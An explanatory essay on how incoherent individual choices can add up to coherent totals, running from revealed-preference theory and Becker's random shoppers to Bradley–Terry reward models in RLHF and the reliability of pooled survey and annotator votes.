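# Aggregate rationality from incoherent individuals, and what it means for inferring values from pooled data

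## Preferences, choices and pooled data: the basic ideas

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences or choices of many people into a single ranking, score or total. Economists do it when they add up what every household buys and treat the total as the purchases of one imagined person, the representative consumer. Machine-learning engineers do it when they ask many people which of two chatbot answers is better and fit one score to all the replies. In both cases, the combined choices can look like those of a sensible person even when the individuals' own choices are not sensible. Sensible people can also add up to a pattern that no sensible person would produce.

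Economists worked this out for markets, mostly between the 1960s and the 1990s. The same questions now arise for language models, whose developers learn "human preferences" from pooled votes.

### Rankings, budgets and the weak axiom

A preference ranking orders all the options a person might face. It must be complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or likes them equally) and transitive (whoever likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z). Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water has such a ranking of the three drinks.

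A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 300 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water would describe the same preferences.

A budget is the set of purchases a person can afford. If a person has $12, and apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, the budget includes twelve apples, or six loaves, or four of each. A demand function gives the purchase a person makes at every combination of prices and income. A shopper with $12 who always spends half her money on each good buys six apples and three loaves at those prices, and three of each if the price of apples rises to $2. Aggregate demand is the sum of what all consumers buy.

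The weak axiom of revealed preference is the rule that someone who chooses x when y is affordable never chooses y when x is affordable. Suppose that on Monday, at the prices above, a man spends his $12 on two apples and five loaves. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and he buys five apples and two loaves. Tuesday's basket would have cost him $9 on Monday, and Monday's basket would have cost him $9 on Tuesday. He could afford either basket on both days, so his choices break the axiom, and no single ranking that counts more food as better can account for both purchases.

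If a person chooses from every possible menu drawn from a finite list of options, some preference ranking accounts for all the choices exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2015). In real purchase records, a researcher sees only a handful of budgets and a cycle may run through three or more baskets, so economists use a stronger condition that rules out cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it contains no such cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys this central result. A computer can check the condition by solving a simple linear programme.

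Preferences are coherent if we can write them as a complete ranking without cycles, and so as a utility function. An individual is incoherent if no single ranking fits their choices. The choices may be random, form a cycle, or depend on the menu. For example, a diner might pick steak from a menu of steak, fish and pasta, but pick fish when the pasta has run out.

### From choices to values

Inferring values from choices means applying these definitions in reverse. The researcher sees what people picked and what else they could have picked, and looks for a ranking that would have led to the same picks. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the method from Paul Samuelson, who introduced the weak axiom in 1938, to Hal Varian, who in 1982 set out the tests that empirical work still uses.

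An economist who writes down a utility function for a shopper is claiming that she buys as if she were maximising it, not that she has it in her head. The usual comparison is with an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict from equations of motion he has never seen. Afriat's theorem justifies this approach for the purchases already observed. If they contain no cycle, they are indistinguishable from the purchases of someone who really does maximise a utility function. The fitted function is also useful for predicting what the shopper would buy at prices nobody has yet faced.

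It also seems to show whether a person is better off, but that inference is much weaker. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate the preferences that describe someone's choices from the "mental preferences" that reflect the person's well-being. In one of their examples, an employer receives the files of two job candidates in an alphabetical pile and takes A, ignoring the contents and simply preferring whichever file is on top. An observer wrongly concludes that the employer thinks A is the better candidate. A more extreme example is a person who, through some mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always picks what will make him least happy. His choices are coherent, but the ranking that fits them is the reverse of his real one.

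So even with one person and perfect data, a good fit shows that a ranking describes the person's choices, but not that it reflects their values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who learn human preferences from behaviour often do not check whether a ranking that fits also reflects values. They adopt from economics the assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences are an adequate stand-in for values. The paper disputes all three assumptions.

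### How a reward model is made

AI developers rely on those assumptions mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask paid or volunteer annotators which of two answers is better. They use these votes to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before this step.

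One comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, shows how little information each vote contains. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The training record contains only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. It doesn't include whether the annotator cared about the name, the caveat or the politeness.

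Developers sometimes deliberately discard detail from preference data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook with the same main title as the survey by Liu and colleagues), describes an early Anthropic interface on which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The engineers reduced each mark to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. Lambert also reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that one of the smaller contracts costs about $500,000. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders have little chance of finding out who the annotators were.

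The step from votes to scores usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The model's assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring y to z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives y about a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score leaves these chances unchanged, and the votes can never determine the absolute level of a score. The size of a gap is meaningful, however, unlike in the shopper's utility function, where 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 were equally good.

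Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes, all of them together, as probable as possible. Take a hundred votes on a single pair, of which y wins 70. The logarithm of the probability of that record is

70 log P + 30 log(1 − P)

which is greatest at P = 0.7. The score gap that produces P = 0.7 is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice a pair may get only one vote, and engineers do not fit a separate number for each response. They take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network until its scores predict the votes. What the network learns from one comparison then affects its scores for similar ones. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, but as Liu and colleagues point out it relies on the same formula.

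With three responses, the formula restricts which vote shares can occur together. If y beats z in 70 per cent of votes and z beats w in 70 per cent, the two score gaps of 0.85 add up, and y has to beat w in about 84 per cent. Annotators' actual votes may not fit this pattern, in which case the fitted scores are a compromise. Rawat notes that this requirement is stricter than the economists' requirement that a shopper's choices contain no cycles, because it restricts the vote shares as well as the order.

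The formula also contains no term for who cast the vote. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and gives each annotator a separate set of probabilities, but the standard fit then depends only on the average of those probabilities, which is the share of annotators' votes that y can expect against z. Here, pooled data means comparisons from many annotators, merged without regard to who made each one.

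Merging people's choices is fairly harmless when they mostly agree and differ through carelessness. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, grant that the method has worked well on tasks of that kind, but they object to its use on prompts where people want different things. Disagreement on those prompts can't be treated, as it usually is, as noise around a common truth, and fitting a model to the merged data settles conflicts between annotators by a rule nobody chose. Rawat is blunter and denies that pooling recovers any neutral "human preference".

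### Four combinations

Individuals can be coherent or not, and so can their total. All four combinations occur, and none needs an exotic setting.

| | Coherent total | Incoherent total |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent individuals** | Everyone in a family ranks pizza over curry over soup, and so do the family's votes. | Three friends each have a firm ranking of pizza, curry and soup, yet their majority votes go round in a circle. |
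| **Incoherent individuals** | Shoppers split their money between apples and bread on a whim, yet the crowd spends about half on each at any prices, like one person with a steady taste for both. | Office workers order whatever stands first on the lunch menu, so the office picks soup over salad on Monday and salad over soup on Tuesday, when the cook reverses the list. |

The friends' majority preferences form a circle. Ana ranks pizza first, then curry, then soup. Ben ranks curry, soup, pizza, and Cleo ranks soup, pizza, curry. Pizza therefore beats curry by two votes to one, curry beats soup by two to one, and soup beats pizza by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied it. Inconsistency can also arise in markets. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem of the 1970s shows that the aggregate demand of consistent consumers can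 break the weak axiom. The example of the whimsical shoppers comes from a 1962 result of Gary Becker's, which showed that budget limits can produce the regular market demand usually attributed to rational choice.

Suppose now that the three friends are annotators and the dishes are responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences between annotators among the ways data violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, and this small pool has both. A Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted to it. By symmetry, the model gives the three responses equal scores and so predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair actually split two to one. A reward model is a utility function by construction, so its scores are coherent whatever data it is fitted to. Their coherence is therefore no evidence about the annotators, though a close match between the scores and the vote shares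 is at least evidence about the pool.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, wrote that "there is simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior." He meant both that a group of rational people may not behave rationally and that a group can look rational even if its members are not. Special assumptions can restore a link. For example, if all consumers have the same tastes and divide their money in the same proportions whether rich or poor, the group behaves like one of them, though Kirman doubted that many economists would find these assumptions plausible.

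He was writing about the economy, so the sentence does not automatically apply to annotators. Annotators vote on pairs just as the friends did, so the voting cycle can arise among them in exactly the same way. Becker's shoppers are only an analogy, because an annotator choosing between two responses has no budget and faces no prices.

Even when the fit is good, it does not show whose values the scores represent, if anyone's. In the earlier example, 70 of the hundred votes were for y, and the score gap was 0.85. A hundred annotators who all think y is better, but who each have a 30 per cent chance of clicking the wrong button, can produce those votes. So can 70 annotators who are certain that y is better and 30 who are just as certain that z is. So can a hundred people who never read the responses and always click the left-hand one, if y happened to be on the left 70 times. The scores are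 identical in all three cases and match the votes perfectly, but they reflect a shared judgment in the first, an average over a disagreement in the second, and the position of the responses on the screen in the third.

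## How budget limits make random shoppers look like one rational consumer

The shoppers who split their money at random come from Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Becker was an unlikely person to invent them, because he made his name applying rational-choice models to marriage, fertility and discrimination. But critics had long complained that real households do not maximise anything, and Becker wanted to know how much of the economics of demand would still hold if they were right. The most important part to preserve was the law of demand, the prediction that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

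### Impulsive shoppers and habitual ones

A shopper has $100 to spend on two goods, x at $2 and y at $1. If she spends all of it, her options lie on a straight budget line, which runs from 50 units of x and no y to 100 units of y and no x. Becker's "impulsive" shopper picks a point on that line at random, with every point equally likely. Nobody can predict what she will buy, but a large crowd of such shoppers will average very close to the midpoint, 25 units of x and 50 of y.

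Now the price of x rises to $4. A price rise also makes people poorer, and Becker wanted to isolate the change in relative prices, so he raised each shopper's income to $150, just enough to afford the old average basket. The new budget line runs from 37.5 units of x to 150 of y, and its midpoint, the new average basket, is 18.75 units of x and 75 of y. On average, the shoppers now buy less x, as a rational consumer would. Their average choices also satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the new average basket would have cost $112.50 at the old prices, more than any shopper had.

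An individual shopper breaks the axiom if she could have afforded each day's basket on the other day. With these numbers, this happens when she buys fewer than 25 units of x before the price rise (a one-in-two chance) and more than 25 after it (one in three). So about one shopper in six makes choices that no single ranking can explain, even though the average of all the shoppers' choices looks consistent.

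Becker's "inert" shopper is the opposite type, who buys whatever she bought last time if she still can. Suppose inert shoppers start out spread evenly along the old budget line. After the price rise, those who used to buy fewer than 25 units of x can still afford their old baskets on $150, and they keep them. The others, who used to buy 37.5 units on average, must choose new baskets. Since 37.5 units is now the most anyone can buy, their average purchase can't rise, and it will fall unless they all spend all their money on x. If they scatter around the midpoint of the new line, the average across all shoppers drops from 25 units to about 15.6.

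With an even spread, this guarantee holds only if the price at least doubles. For smaller rises, the displaced shoppers could crowd towards the x end of the line and push the average up, and Becker claimed only that average purchases tend to fall. In his own example, a 10 per cent price rise cuts inert shoppers' purchases by about 30 per cent. His arithmetic leaves the extra income out of the new midpoint, and including it makes the fall about 27 per cent. Either figure is a large response for people defined by avoiding change. It is that large because Becker assumed they jump to the middle of the line as soon as they can't afford their old basket.

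Shoppers who act partly from habit and partly on impulse fall between the two types, and Becker argued that their average demand should slope down as well. He also considered shoppers who pick at random from everything they can afford, including baskets that leave money unspent. Their average basket is at the centre of gravity of the triangle under the budget line, and this point also shifts away from x when x becomes more expensive.

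He made a parallel argument about firms. A firm with a fixed sum to spend on labour and machines also faces a budget line, so firms that choose at random will on average use less of whichever input has become more expensive. On the selling side, firms are constrained because they cannot lose money for ever. A higher price lets more firms survive, and lets each one survive at a wider range of outputs. This half of the argument is looser, because each firm's range widens towards smaller outputs as well as larger ones. A firm choosing at random from that range will produce more on average only if the range widens more at the top.

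### The utility function that fits the average

Becker relied on a diagram and an even spread of choices. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short algebraic version that needs neither. Let a be the share of her income that a shopper spends on x. It is a random number between 0 and 1, with mean m. If her income is I and the prices are p for x and q for y, she buys

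x = aI/p and y = (1 − a)I/q

Her spending adds up to aI + (1 − a)I = I, so she is always on her budget line. Only a is random, and the averages over a large crowd are therefore

average x = mI/p and average y = (1 − m)I/q

This time the shoppers get no extra income when the price of x rises from 2 to 4. With an income of 100 and a mean share of one half, their average purchases of x fall from 25 to 12.5, and their average purchases of y stay at 50.

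Now take a single consumer who does maximise a utility function, of the form

U(x, y) = x^m · y^(1 − m)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Its logarithm, m log x + (1 − m) log y, ranks baskets in the same order and is easier to work with. One more unit of x adds about m/x to it, so one more dollar spent on x adds m/(p·x). One more dollar spent on y adds (1 − m)/(q·y). At the best affordable basket these must be equal, or she could gain by moving a dollar from one good to the other. Setting them equal gives

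(p·x)/(q·y) = m/(1 − m)

She spends a fraction m of her income I on x and the rest on y. She therefore buys mI/p units of x, which equals the crowd's average at every price and income.

A researcher who saw only the averages in the example would find that U = √(x·y) fits them perfectly, but none of the shoppers has this utility function. A shopper who had it would spend exactly half her money on x every time, whereas on any given day half of Becker's impulsive shoppers spend less than a quarter or more than three quarters of their money on x. The average purchases depend only on the mean share spent on each good, so the researcher would infer the same function if each shopper tossed a coin and spent everything on x for heads or on y for tails.

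Peck had earlier simulated such a crowd on a spreadsheet for students, in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (2004). Of the 14 shoppers he lists, eight bought less x at a lower price in at least one comparison, including four who did so when the price fell from 2 to 1. The whole simulated crowd bought an average of 42.6 units at a price of 1, 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4, where the formula gives 50, 25 and 12.5. Peck then repeated the exercise with incomes adjusted for the price changes. In a group of ten, the average purchase of x rose when the price doubled, but in a group of fifty it fell as expected. For impulsive shoppers of Becker's kind, the chance of such a rise is roughly one in seven with ten people and less than one in a hundred with fifty.

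Peck states the derivation's one condition, which is that the distribution of the shares must not change with prices or income. Suppose x is a perfume that people find more appealing when it is expensive, and the mean share rises from 0.3 at a price of 2 to 0.7 at a price of 4. Average purchases then rise from 15 to 17.5, although every shopper has stayed within her budget. So the budget limit does not produce the law of demand by itself, but it does for people whose spending shares, however erratic, don't drift upwards with the price.

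### Crowds of people who differ

Peck's shoppers all draw from the same distribution. Real people differ, and two results from the 1980s and early 1990s show that these differences can make the total more regular.

Werner Hildenbrand's 1983 argument concerns income. Rational consumers can violate the law of demand in one well-known case. When bread gets more expensive, a poor family may have to give up meat and eat more bread. This can happen only if the family buys less bread as it gets richer. Hildenbrand considered consumers with the same spending pattern but different incomes, with fewer people at each higher income level. Someone with no income buys no bread, so bread purchases have to rise with income before they can fall.

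A family with income I buys an amount x(I) of bread. When the price rises slightly, the family loses purchasing power in proportion to the amount it buys. This loss changes its bread purchases by −x(I)·x′(I) per unit of price rise, where x′(I) is the rate at which purchases grow with income, so it increases purchases only where x′(I) is negative. But x(I)·x′(I) is half the derivative of x(I)², so its average over incomes spread evenly from zero to T is x(T)²/(2T), which is never negative. Families that buy more bread because they have become poorer are therefore at least offset by families that buy less. The same holds if the poor outnumber the rich, since any such population is a mixture of even spreads with different top incomes.

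Market demand for each good therefore slopes down even when some consumers' demand does not. As Kirman points out, total demand satisfies a stronger condition than individual demand does. He considers the assumed income distribution unacceptable. Real distributions rise to a peak before they fall, because few people live on almost nothing. Hildenbrand later offered a different argument that avoids this assumption about income.

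Jean-Michel Grandmont's 1992 result relies much less on individual rationality. It starts with a rule for dividing a budget between goods, sensible or not, and a crowd of people who follow versions of that rule that differ in the prices at which they react. One person might respond to a price of $4 as another does to $2 or $8. If these reaction points are spread widely and evenly enough, doubling the price changes what each person does but hardly changes the mix of behaviour in the crowd, because other people take up the behaviour that the first ones drop. The average share of income spent on x therefore barely changes. That share is Peck's m, so the crowd's demand is close to mI/p, the demand of a Cobb–Douglas consumer. In the perfume example, everyone reacted to the same price rise at once. If the buyers' reaction points had been scattered across a wide range of prices, the average share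 would have stayed roughly the same.

For this result, Kirman writes, "it is enough that agents respect their budget constraints", and he calls the finding highly destructive for economists who insist on deriving market demand from individual maximisation. He adds that the Cobb–Douglas consumer obtained at the limit does not represent the people in the crowd in any meaningful way. He also mentions a similar result about production from 1955, in which Hendrik Houthakker showed that a whole sector can behave as if it had a smooth Cobb–Douglas technology even though no firm in it can substitute labour for machines. This happens when every firm uses inputs in fixed proportions and those proportions vary across firms in a particular way.

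### Kirzner's objection and the zero-intelligence traders

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied to Becker within six months. He accepted that random or habitual shoppers would respond to prices as Becker described, but asked where the prices came from. Suppose bread is too cheap and the shelves are empty by noon. In ordinary price theory, a disappointed customer offers more the next day, or the baker charges more. Becker's shoppers learn nothing from an empty shelf, so they can't push the price towards the level at which supply meets demand. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, restates the point that Becker had not got rid of rationality, since he presumably left firms to set prices and respond to changes rationally.

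Boettke and Sautet's 2009 introduction to Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* summarises a broader charge, that Becker had tacitly assumed that people pursue objectives. This is hard to sustain against a shopper who might as well be choosing at random from the points on her budget line. Kirzner's question about prices is better. Becker did not acknowledge it in his reply of February 1963, according to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*. They suspect that he was taking for granted the "Walrasian auctioneer", an imaginary official who calls out prices until supply equals demand. Kirzner published a rejoinder, neither man gave way, and Becker did not mention the exchange when he reprinted his paper in 1976. Kirzner's objection does show that Becker had explained only a demand curve, not a whole market. It matters much less when fitting a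 utility function to recorded purchases, because the prices are already in the record.

Thirty years later, an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993) gave a partial answer. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people trading in a double auction, where buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, soon settle near the price that theory predicts. Gode and Sunder replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that didn't observe, remember or learn anything. Each buyer program had an assigned value for the good and bid a random amount between zero and that value. Each seller program had an assigned cost and asked a random amount between that cost and a ceiling. For comparison, Gode and Sunder also ran markets in which the programs could bid and ask without regard to value or cost.

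They measured allocative efficiency, the percentage of the maximum possible gains from trade that the market achieved. With the limits on bids and asks, efficiency came close to 100 per cent, and prices moved towards equilibrium much as they had with human traders. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer take this as the reply to Kirzner that Becker never gave, because the auction's rules generate prices without an auctioneer or a purposeful trader.

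In their example, a car is worth $5,000 to the buyer and $4,000 to the seller. Any price in between produces a joint gain of $1,000, whether it is chosen shrewdly or at random. The limits rule out every trade that would destroy value, so most of the remaining inefficiency comes from the wrong people trading with each other.

Gode and Sunder's rule, which they called a budget constraint and described as discipline imposed by the market, differs from Becker's budget. Becker's shoppers can't spend money they don't have, but they are free to waste what they do have. The constrained programs never pay more than the good is worth to them, which takes some rationality, and no ordinary shop enforces it. The details of the auction also matter, since later simulations found that efficiency depends on how often the traders redraw their offers. Measuring efficiency also requires the values that the experimenters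 handed out. Becker's impulsive shoppers have no values, so the percentage has no meaning for them.

### What the result does to welfare economics

Becker hoped that his paper would defend economic theory. If impulsive and inert households generate the same demand curves as rational ones, then finding such households does not undermine the curves. "Households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", he wrote, which *Gary Becker, RIP* (2014) quotes with a warning. The line is right if "rational" means only that demand slopes down, but not if it means that the market gives people what is best for them, because the usual proof that markets are efficient requires individuals to optimise.

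Becker wrote that a defence of the theorems is not necessarily a defence of individual rationality. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he says that downward-sloping demand, the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational, is equally good evidence for treating them "as if" they were irrational. He drew a comparison with physics, where a large body can move smoothly while its molecules move erratically, so the theory of molecules is not a miniature of the theory of large bodies. He thought economists had wrongly modelled the household as a small copy of the market.

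In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018) draws the conclusion that Becker avoided, and admits to reading Becker's paper "maliciously", in ways Becker disclaimed. Shalizi argues that welfare economics relies on one assumption to connect it to reality, which is that people's choices reflect their own judgments of what is good for them. Under that assumption, market prices and quantities reveal a great deal about how well off people are. But we can't draw that inference if the same prices and quantities would appear even if people made no such judgments.

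In Peck's example, the crowd's average purchases of x fell from 25 to 12.5 when the price rose, and the fitted function was √(x·y). Someone who took this function as a measure of well-being would calculate that well-being fell from about 35.4 to 25, and that the representative consumer would need an income of about $141 to restore it. They would conclude that the price rise cost each shopper $41. This calculation is standard, but it doesn't describe any of these shoppers. They can afford less than before, which may well matter to them, but their purchases don't show how much it matters.

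Shalizi also objects to Becker's use of the result to defend the rationality assumption. He says that keeping an assumption because it is superfluous is a very strange rule of method. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reach a similar position from Milton Friedman's view that economists should judge assumptions only by the predictions they yield. If random choice predicts downward-sloping demand as well as rational choice does, and assumes less, then by Friedman's standard economists should drop the rationality requirement. They could still explain why the market is orderly, but they could no longer claim that it is optimal.

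This argument is persuasive when the evidence is downward-sloping demand. But Shalizi goes too far when he says that it doesn't matter how consumers make decisions so long as they have budgets, as the perfume buyers show. The argument also doesn't prove that people lack preferences, or that no data could reveal them. Repeated choices by the same person would distinguish a dart-thrower from a Cobb–Douglas consumer within a few days. Becker's example shows only that we can't tell them apart from the crowd's average choices.

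Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, points out another limit: Becker's argument works only where a price change directly alters what people can choose. His example is a pedestrian who hands over his wallet because he expects a mugger to shoot if he walks on. The threat makes walking on more dangerous, but both options remain open, so a pedestrian who chose at random would walk on just as often with a mugger there as without one. Annotators have no budget either, so if they click at random, their votes split evenly whatever the responses contain. Any clear pattern in pooled votes must come from something other than Becker's mechanism, such as errors that cancel out around a shared opinion.

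### Random choice as a benchmark

Researchers who test whether people are rational also use the impulsive shopper, who chooses at random, as a benchmark. Making a series of purchases without breaking the weak axiom is impressive only if a person choosing at random would probably have broken it. When the price of x rises from 2 to 4 and income stays at 100, the new budget line lies inside the old one and the two never cross at a basket containing both goods. As Peck notes, any two choices from lines that do not cross fit some utility function, so nobody can fail the test. If income rises to 150, the lines do cross, and one random shopper in six fails. About 16 per cent of random shoppers would still pass ten separate tests of that kind, each with a fresh pair of choices.

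Stephen Bronars cited Becker's paper in a comment on Varian's tests of consistency, and random choice became a standard alternative to rational choice in experiments on consumer demand. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that test the random and rational explanations against each other. Their later survey, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, covers six such experiments. It concludes that the "as if" defence of rational choice, which holds that people act as if they maximised utility, is weak in several senses, and that relying on it has made the experiments worse.

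## When individual errors cancel out and when they do not

Pooled votes can favour the better answer even if many annotators make mistakes. The usual explanation is that the mistakes go in different directions and cancel out in the average. They cancel out only if they are largely independent. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether voters' mistakes are independent. There is less evidence about annotators, and it is more recent.

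### What averaging removes

Suppose a crowd guesses the weight of a suitcase, and each person's error is independent, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 6 kg. The typical error of the average of n guesses is then 6/√n kg, which is 0.6 kg for 100 people and 0.06 kg for 10,000. Now suppose the suitcase also looks heavier than it is, which adds 2 kg to everyone's guess. The average is then 2 kg too high, give or take 0.6 kg for 100 people and 0.06 kg for 10,000, because averaging more guesses reduces the independent errors but not the shared one.

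Many errors fall between these extremes, because people who have had the same training or read the same instructions make partly similar mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n people's errors is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. With a correlation of only 0.1, the variance never falls below σ²/10, so the average of a crowd of any size is no more accurate than the average of ten independent people.

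Random errors can also cancel out in votes. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators know which of two answers is better and the other 80 per cent guess at random. The better answer wins with 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the votes. But suppose the 80 per cent instead pick the longer answer 70 per cent of the time. If the better answer is the shorter one, it gets only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44 per cent of the votes and loses.

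Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time. When each voter's chance is below 50 per cent, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 44 per cent, the majority of 101 voters is right about one time in nine, and the majority of 1,001 is right less than one time in ten thousand.

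A milder bias would not have changed the winner. With 20 per cent of annotators informed, the shorter answer keeps its majority as long as the others pick the longer one less than 62.5 per cent of the time. Caplan (2008) similarly argues in *Majorities Against Utility* that voters who are slightly too keen on war will still choose peace if peace is clearly better. He adds that this protection exists only for yes-or-no decisions. When the choice is a matter of degree, any bias shifts the result.

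Reward scores depend on how large a majority an answer wins, not only on whether it wins. If the uninformed annotators pick the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, the better answer wins 52 per cent of votes when it is shorter and 68 per cent when it is longer. The Bradley–Terry model converts those shares into score gaps of 0.08 and 0.75, so the same advantage in quality produces a gap about nine times as large when the better answer is longer.

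Random guessing affects the scores even when it is unbiased. A 60 per cent share for the better answer gives a gap of 0.41. If half the annotators had known which answer was better, it would have won 75 per cent and the gap would have been 1.10. So the size of the gap depends partly on how many annotators knew which answer was better, not only on how much better it was.

### Non-attitudes and the rational public

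In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions more than once, people's first answers on several issues were a poor guide to their later ones. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". Converse thought that, much as in the coin-tossing example, a minority held firm views and the majority answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with settled views look just as unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use Converse's work as a starting point for their study of annotators in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

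Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted that individuals might be this erratic but denied that it mattered for public opinion as a whole. Their *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988) summarised their work on hundreds of American surveys dating back to 1935. They found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, and on 58 per cent of them the public's answers changed by less than six percentage points. Opinion swung back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal such swings.

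People who answered by tossing a coin would also produce stable totals, since they would split evenly every time. Page and Shapiro replied that the totals are not even splits. Majorities are often lopsided, and they differ from one policy to the next in ways that make sense. Typically, they wrote, the majority positions add up to a set of beliefs that one intelligent and reasonably well-informed person could hold. That person is like the representative consumer, but with views on defence and welfare. They could only partly test whether the majority positions were coherent, because most of the surveys asked people to favour or oppose one policy, not to rank several. They acknowledged that such answers can't show whether majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

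They thought two kinds of cancellation probably explained the pattern. Errors in measuring opinions average out, and so do temporary changes of mind, because people drift in opposite directions. This was the key point of their book *The Rational Public* (1992). In a passage reproduced in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, they argued that a poll could therefore measure the public's long-term preferences accurately even if individual answers were shallow and fluctuating.

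But we should also expect stable, lopsided and coherent answers if people share a mistake. If everyone in the country has heard the same false report, they will give the same wrong answer in every poll. Page and Shapiro were aware of this danger. They had found that television news, especially its experts and commentators, accounted for most short-term changes in opinion, and they suspected that the news leaned towards nationalism, incumbents and the status quo. They treated this as a problem with the information people receive, not with the public's ability to use it, but that distinction doesn't much help someone trying to infer people's values from a poll.

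Larry Bartels tested the cancellation argument directly in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used survey data from six American presidential elections to estimate how each respondent would have voted if fully informed, and compared this with how they were actually likely to vote. The average gap was about ten percentage points per person. If those gaps had been independent, they would have averaged out to around a thousandth of a point in an electorate of 100 million. Instead, presidents running for re-election did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Aggregation removed much of the error, but enough remained to decide a close election.

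Althaus (1998), *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used the 1988 and 1992 election surveys to estimate what the public's policy opinions would have been if everyone had been equally well informed. Actual opinion looked more progressive than this estimate on some issues and more conservative on others. Althaus (2003), *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, concludes that surveyed opinion sometimes reflects something like the will of the people but frequently does not.

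Political knowledge is very unequal. In the 1992 survey, the best-informed quarter of respondents answered an average of 15.6 out of 18 factual questions correctly, while the worst-informed quarter averaged 2.5. Some kinds of people are also much more likely than others to be in the top quarter. This is a problem even when random answers cancel out, because the remaining opinions are those of the informed.

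In a hypothetical town, 80 per cent of people are tenants and 20 per cent are landlords. A proposed law would help every tenant and hurt every landlord, but only one tenant in ten understands it, compared with four landlords in ten. Informed tenants and informed landlords each make up 8 per cent of the town, so their answers to a poll cancel out. Everyone else answers at random, with even odds of yes or no. The poll shows the town evenly divided over a law that 80 per cent would support if they understood it, even though nobody is biased and all the individual errors are random.

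Bartels and Althaus both had to simulate informed opinion by assuming that uninformed people, if informed, would think like informed people of a similar background. But people who follow politics may also differ in personality or interest, which could explain some of the gap between actual and simulated opinion. The results are still strong evidence against complete cancellation, because those differences would have to explain the gap in elections as well as on a range of policy questions. Caplan goes further and says that voters' errors compound. Bartels's numbers don't support that as a general rule, since the electorate as a whole was closer to its informed choice than the average voter was.

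### Interaction can shrink or magnify an error

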